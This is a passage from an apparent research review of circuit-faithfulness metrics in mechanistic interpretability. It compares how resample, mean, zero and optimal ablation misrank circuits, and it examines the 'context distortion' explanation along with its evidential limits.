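- behaviour, the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, always under resampling (for Greater-Than, the share of valid endings)

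A pair is misranked if the circuit with the worse behaviour gets the better faithfulness score. The table gives misranked pairs as a percentage of all pairs, including ties. The last two rows cover circuits found by four search methods, and both circuits in each pair were found by the same method for the same task.

| Circuits compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, edited | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
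| Greater-Than, edited | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring, edited | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym, edited | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Ten InterpBench tasks, edited | 3.1 | 6.0 | 33.2 |
| Four published tasks, found by search | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| Ten InterpBench tasks, found by search | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.9 |

On Greater-Than, zero ablation ranked pairs of edited circuits less accurately than chance, and when it misranked a pair, the circuit it ranked higher was on average 25.5 points worse. Changing the score does not solve the problem. For circuits found by search on the published tasks, resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities.

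The measure of behaviour favours resampling because it uses resampling itself. If mean ablation misranks a pair of circuits by this measure, it disagrees with resampling about which is better, but that alone doesn't establish that resampling is right. Docstring gives good reason for doubt, because the published circuit agrees with the model only 34% of the time by this measure. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of the hand-found Docstring circuit, resampling cut correct agreement from 77.1% to 47.2%. On this task, the measure may partly reflect how well a circuit withstands resampled values.

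Many misrankings under resampling are also very small. For circuits found by search on the published tasks, the median loss was 0.67 points. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is two answers out of 300, because each of the 100 prompts ran with three sets of replacement values. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by at least 5 points.

Comparisons between ablation rules also need care because a result can be significant under one rule but not another even when the difference between the rules is not significant. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a result on subject–verb agreement was significant under resampling but not under zero or mean ablation, yet no direct comparison between the rules was significant after correction for multiple tests. Zero ablation had cut the circuits' accuracy to 33–51%, which left little effect to detect.

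The case against zero ablation is much stronger, because it holds on models whose circuits are known. The InterpBench circuits match their models on 97–100% of answers under resampling, so resampling does them little harm and the yardstick is more trustworthy there. Zero ablation still misranked a third of the edited pairs. In one task, it misranked 72% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an edited version, by 61 points on average, while mean ablation misranked none of those comparisons.

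### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute these reversals to "context distortion", the change in a circuit's inputs when replacement values take the place of signals from the rest of the model. A circuit can then score well because it performs well with the replacement values rather than because it does what the model does.

This is close to Li and Janson's idea of spoofing but broader, because a distorted context can also help a circuit or harm one circuit more than another.

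To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits found by search. Half the pairs came from resampling, a quarter from mean ablation and a quarter from zero ablation. Every pair was misranked on both validation and test prompts and differed in behaviour by at least 0.5 points. They grouped the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them, then restored the intact model's signals on some of the groups. They tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A restoration counted as a repair only if the better circuit then had the better score on both sets of prompts.

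For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration repaired the pair, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. The resampling result is notable because every resampled value comes from a real prompt. Small changes were often enough, as 60 pairs had a repair at the 5% level. The typical successful restoration at that level involved the inputs to a single component and 17 connections.

The experiment shows that rankings depend heavily on context, but the figure of 96 is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes. Each pair had up to 50 chances of repair, and even arbitrary changes to the context might reverse a close ranking in one of them. Testing on new prompts guards against luck with particular prompts but does not rule out this explanation. Geng and colleagues note that they ran no matched random controls. A useful control would start with correctly ranked pairs and count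 how often the same procedure makes the ranking wrong. Restored signals can also supply information that neither circuit would compute.

### What this means for trained constants

Geng and colleagues did not test optimal ablation, but their results strengthen the complaint that led to it, by showing that ordinary replacement values can distort scores. The trained constants used in optimal ablation should reduce some of this distortion.

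In Zhang and colleagues' Docstring results, the EAP-IG circuit has the lowest f of the four under mean ablation, 0.651, although it agrees with the model more often than the other three do. Trained constants bring its f to 1.043, and its overall agreement remains the highest by more than 10 points. In this case, the trained constants corrected a score that had understated how well the best circuit matches the model. The four circuits differ in size, so this is not quite the comparison that Geng and colleagues made.

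Optimal ablation trains new constants for every circuit, so competing circuits run in different contexts. If the worse circuit gains more from its constants, this could introduce a new error in the ranking. The optimality theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares replacement values for one circuit and doesn't rank different circuits. A trained constant also differs greatly from a restored signal, which varies with the prompt and can carry information about it. The constant can only put the retained components into a better average state.

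Tests on models with known circuits would best show which effect is larger, but MIB has the only one that uses optimal ablation. When Mueller and colleagues ranked edges in that test by attribution patching, the rankings scored between 0.73 and 0.78 with all three kinds of replacement value, where 1 is perfect. Random rankings scored 0.44. Changing the search method made more difference, since two versions of EAP-IG with counterfactual values scored 0.71 and 0.81.

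This test penalises omissions as well as false inclusions, which a faithfulness score may not do. One of its results suggests that a method can score well on faithfulness without finding the correct edges. Ablating each edge individually gave the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02), but scored only 0.28 on the model with the known circuit, worse than random. The two figures come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, so the comparison is a reason for caution but doesn't establish the point.

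None of this tests trained constants as Li and Janson use them, to score a finished circuit. Geng and colleagues' 100 pairs would allow a more direct test with a manageable amount of computation, since they involve at most 200 circuits. Half of the pairs come from models whose circuits are known. The test would show whether the KL divergence, with constants trained for each circuit, picks out the better circuit more often than resampling, mean and zero ablation did, or misranks the same pairs.
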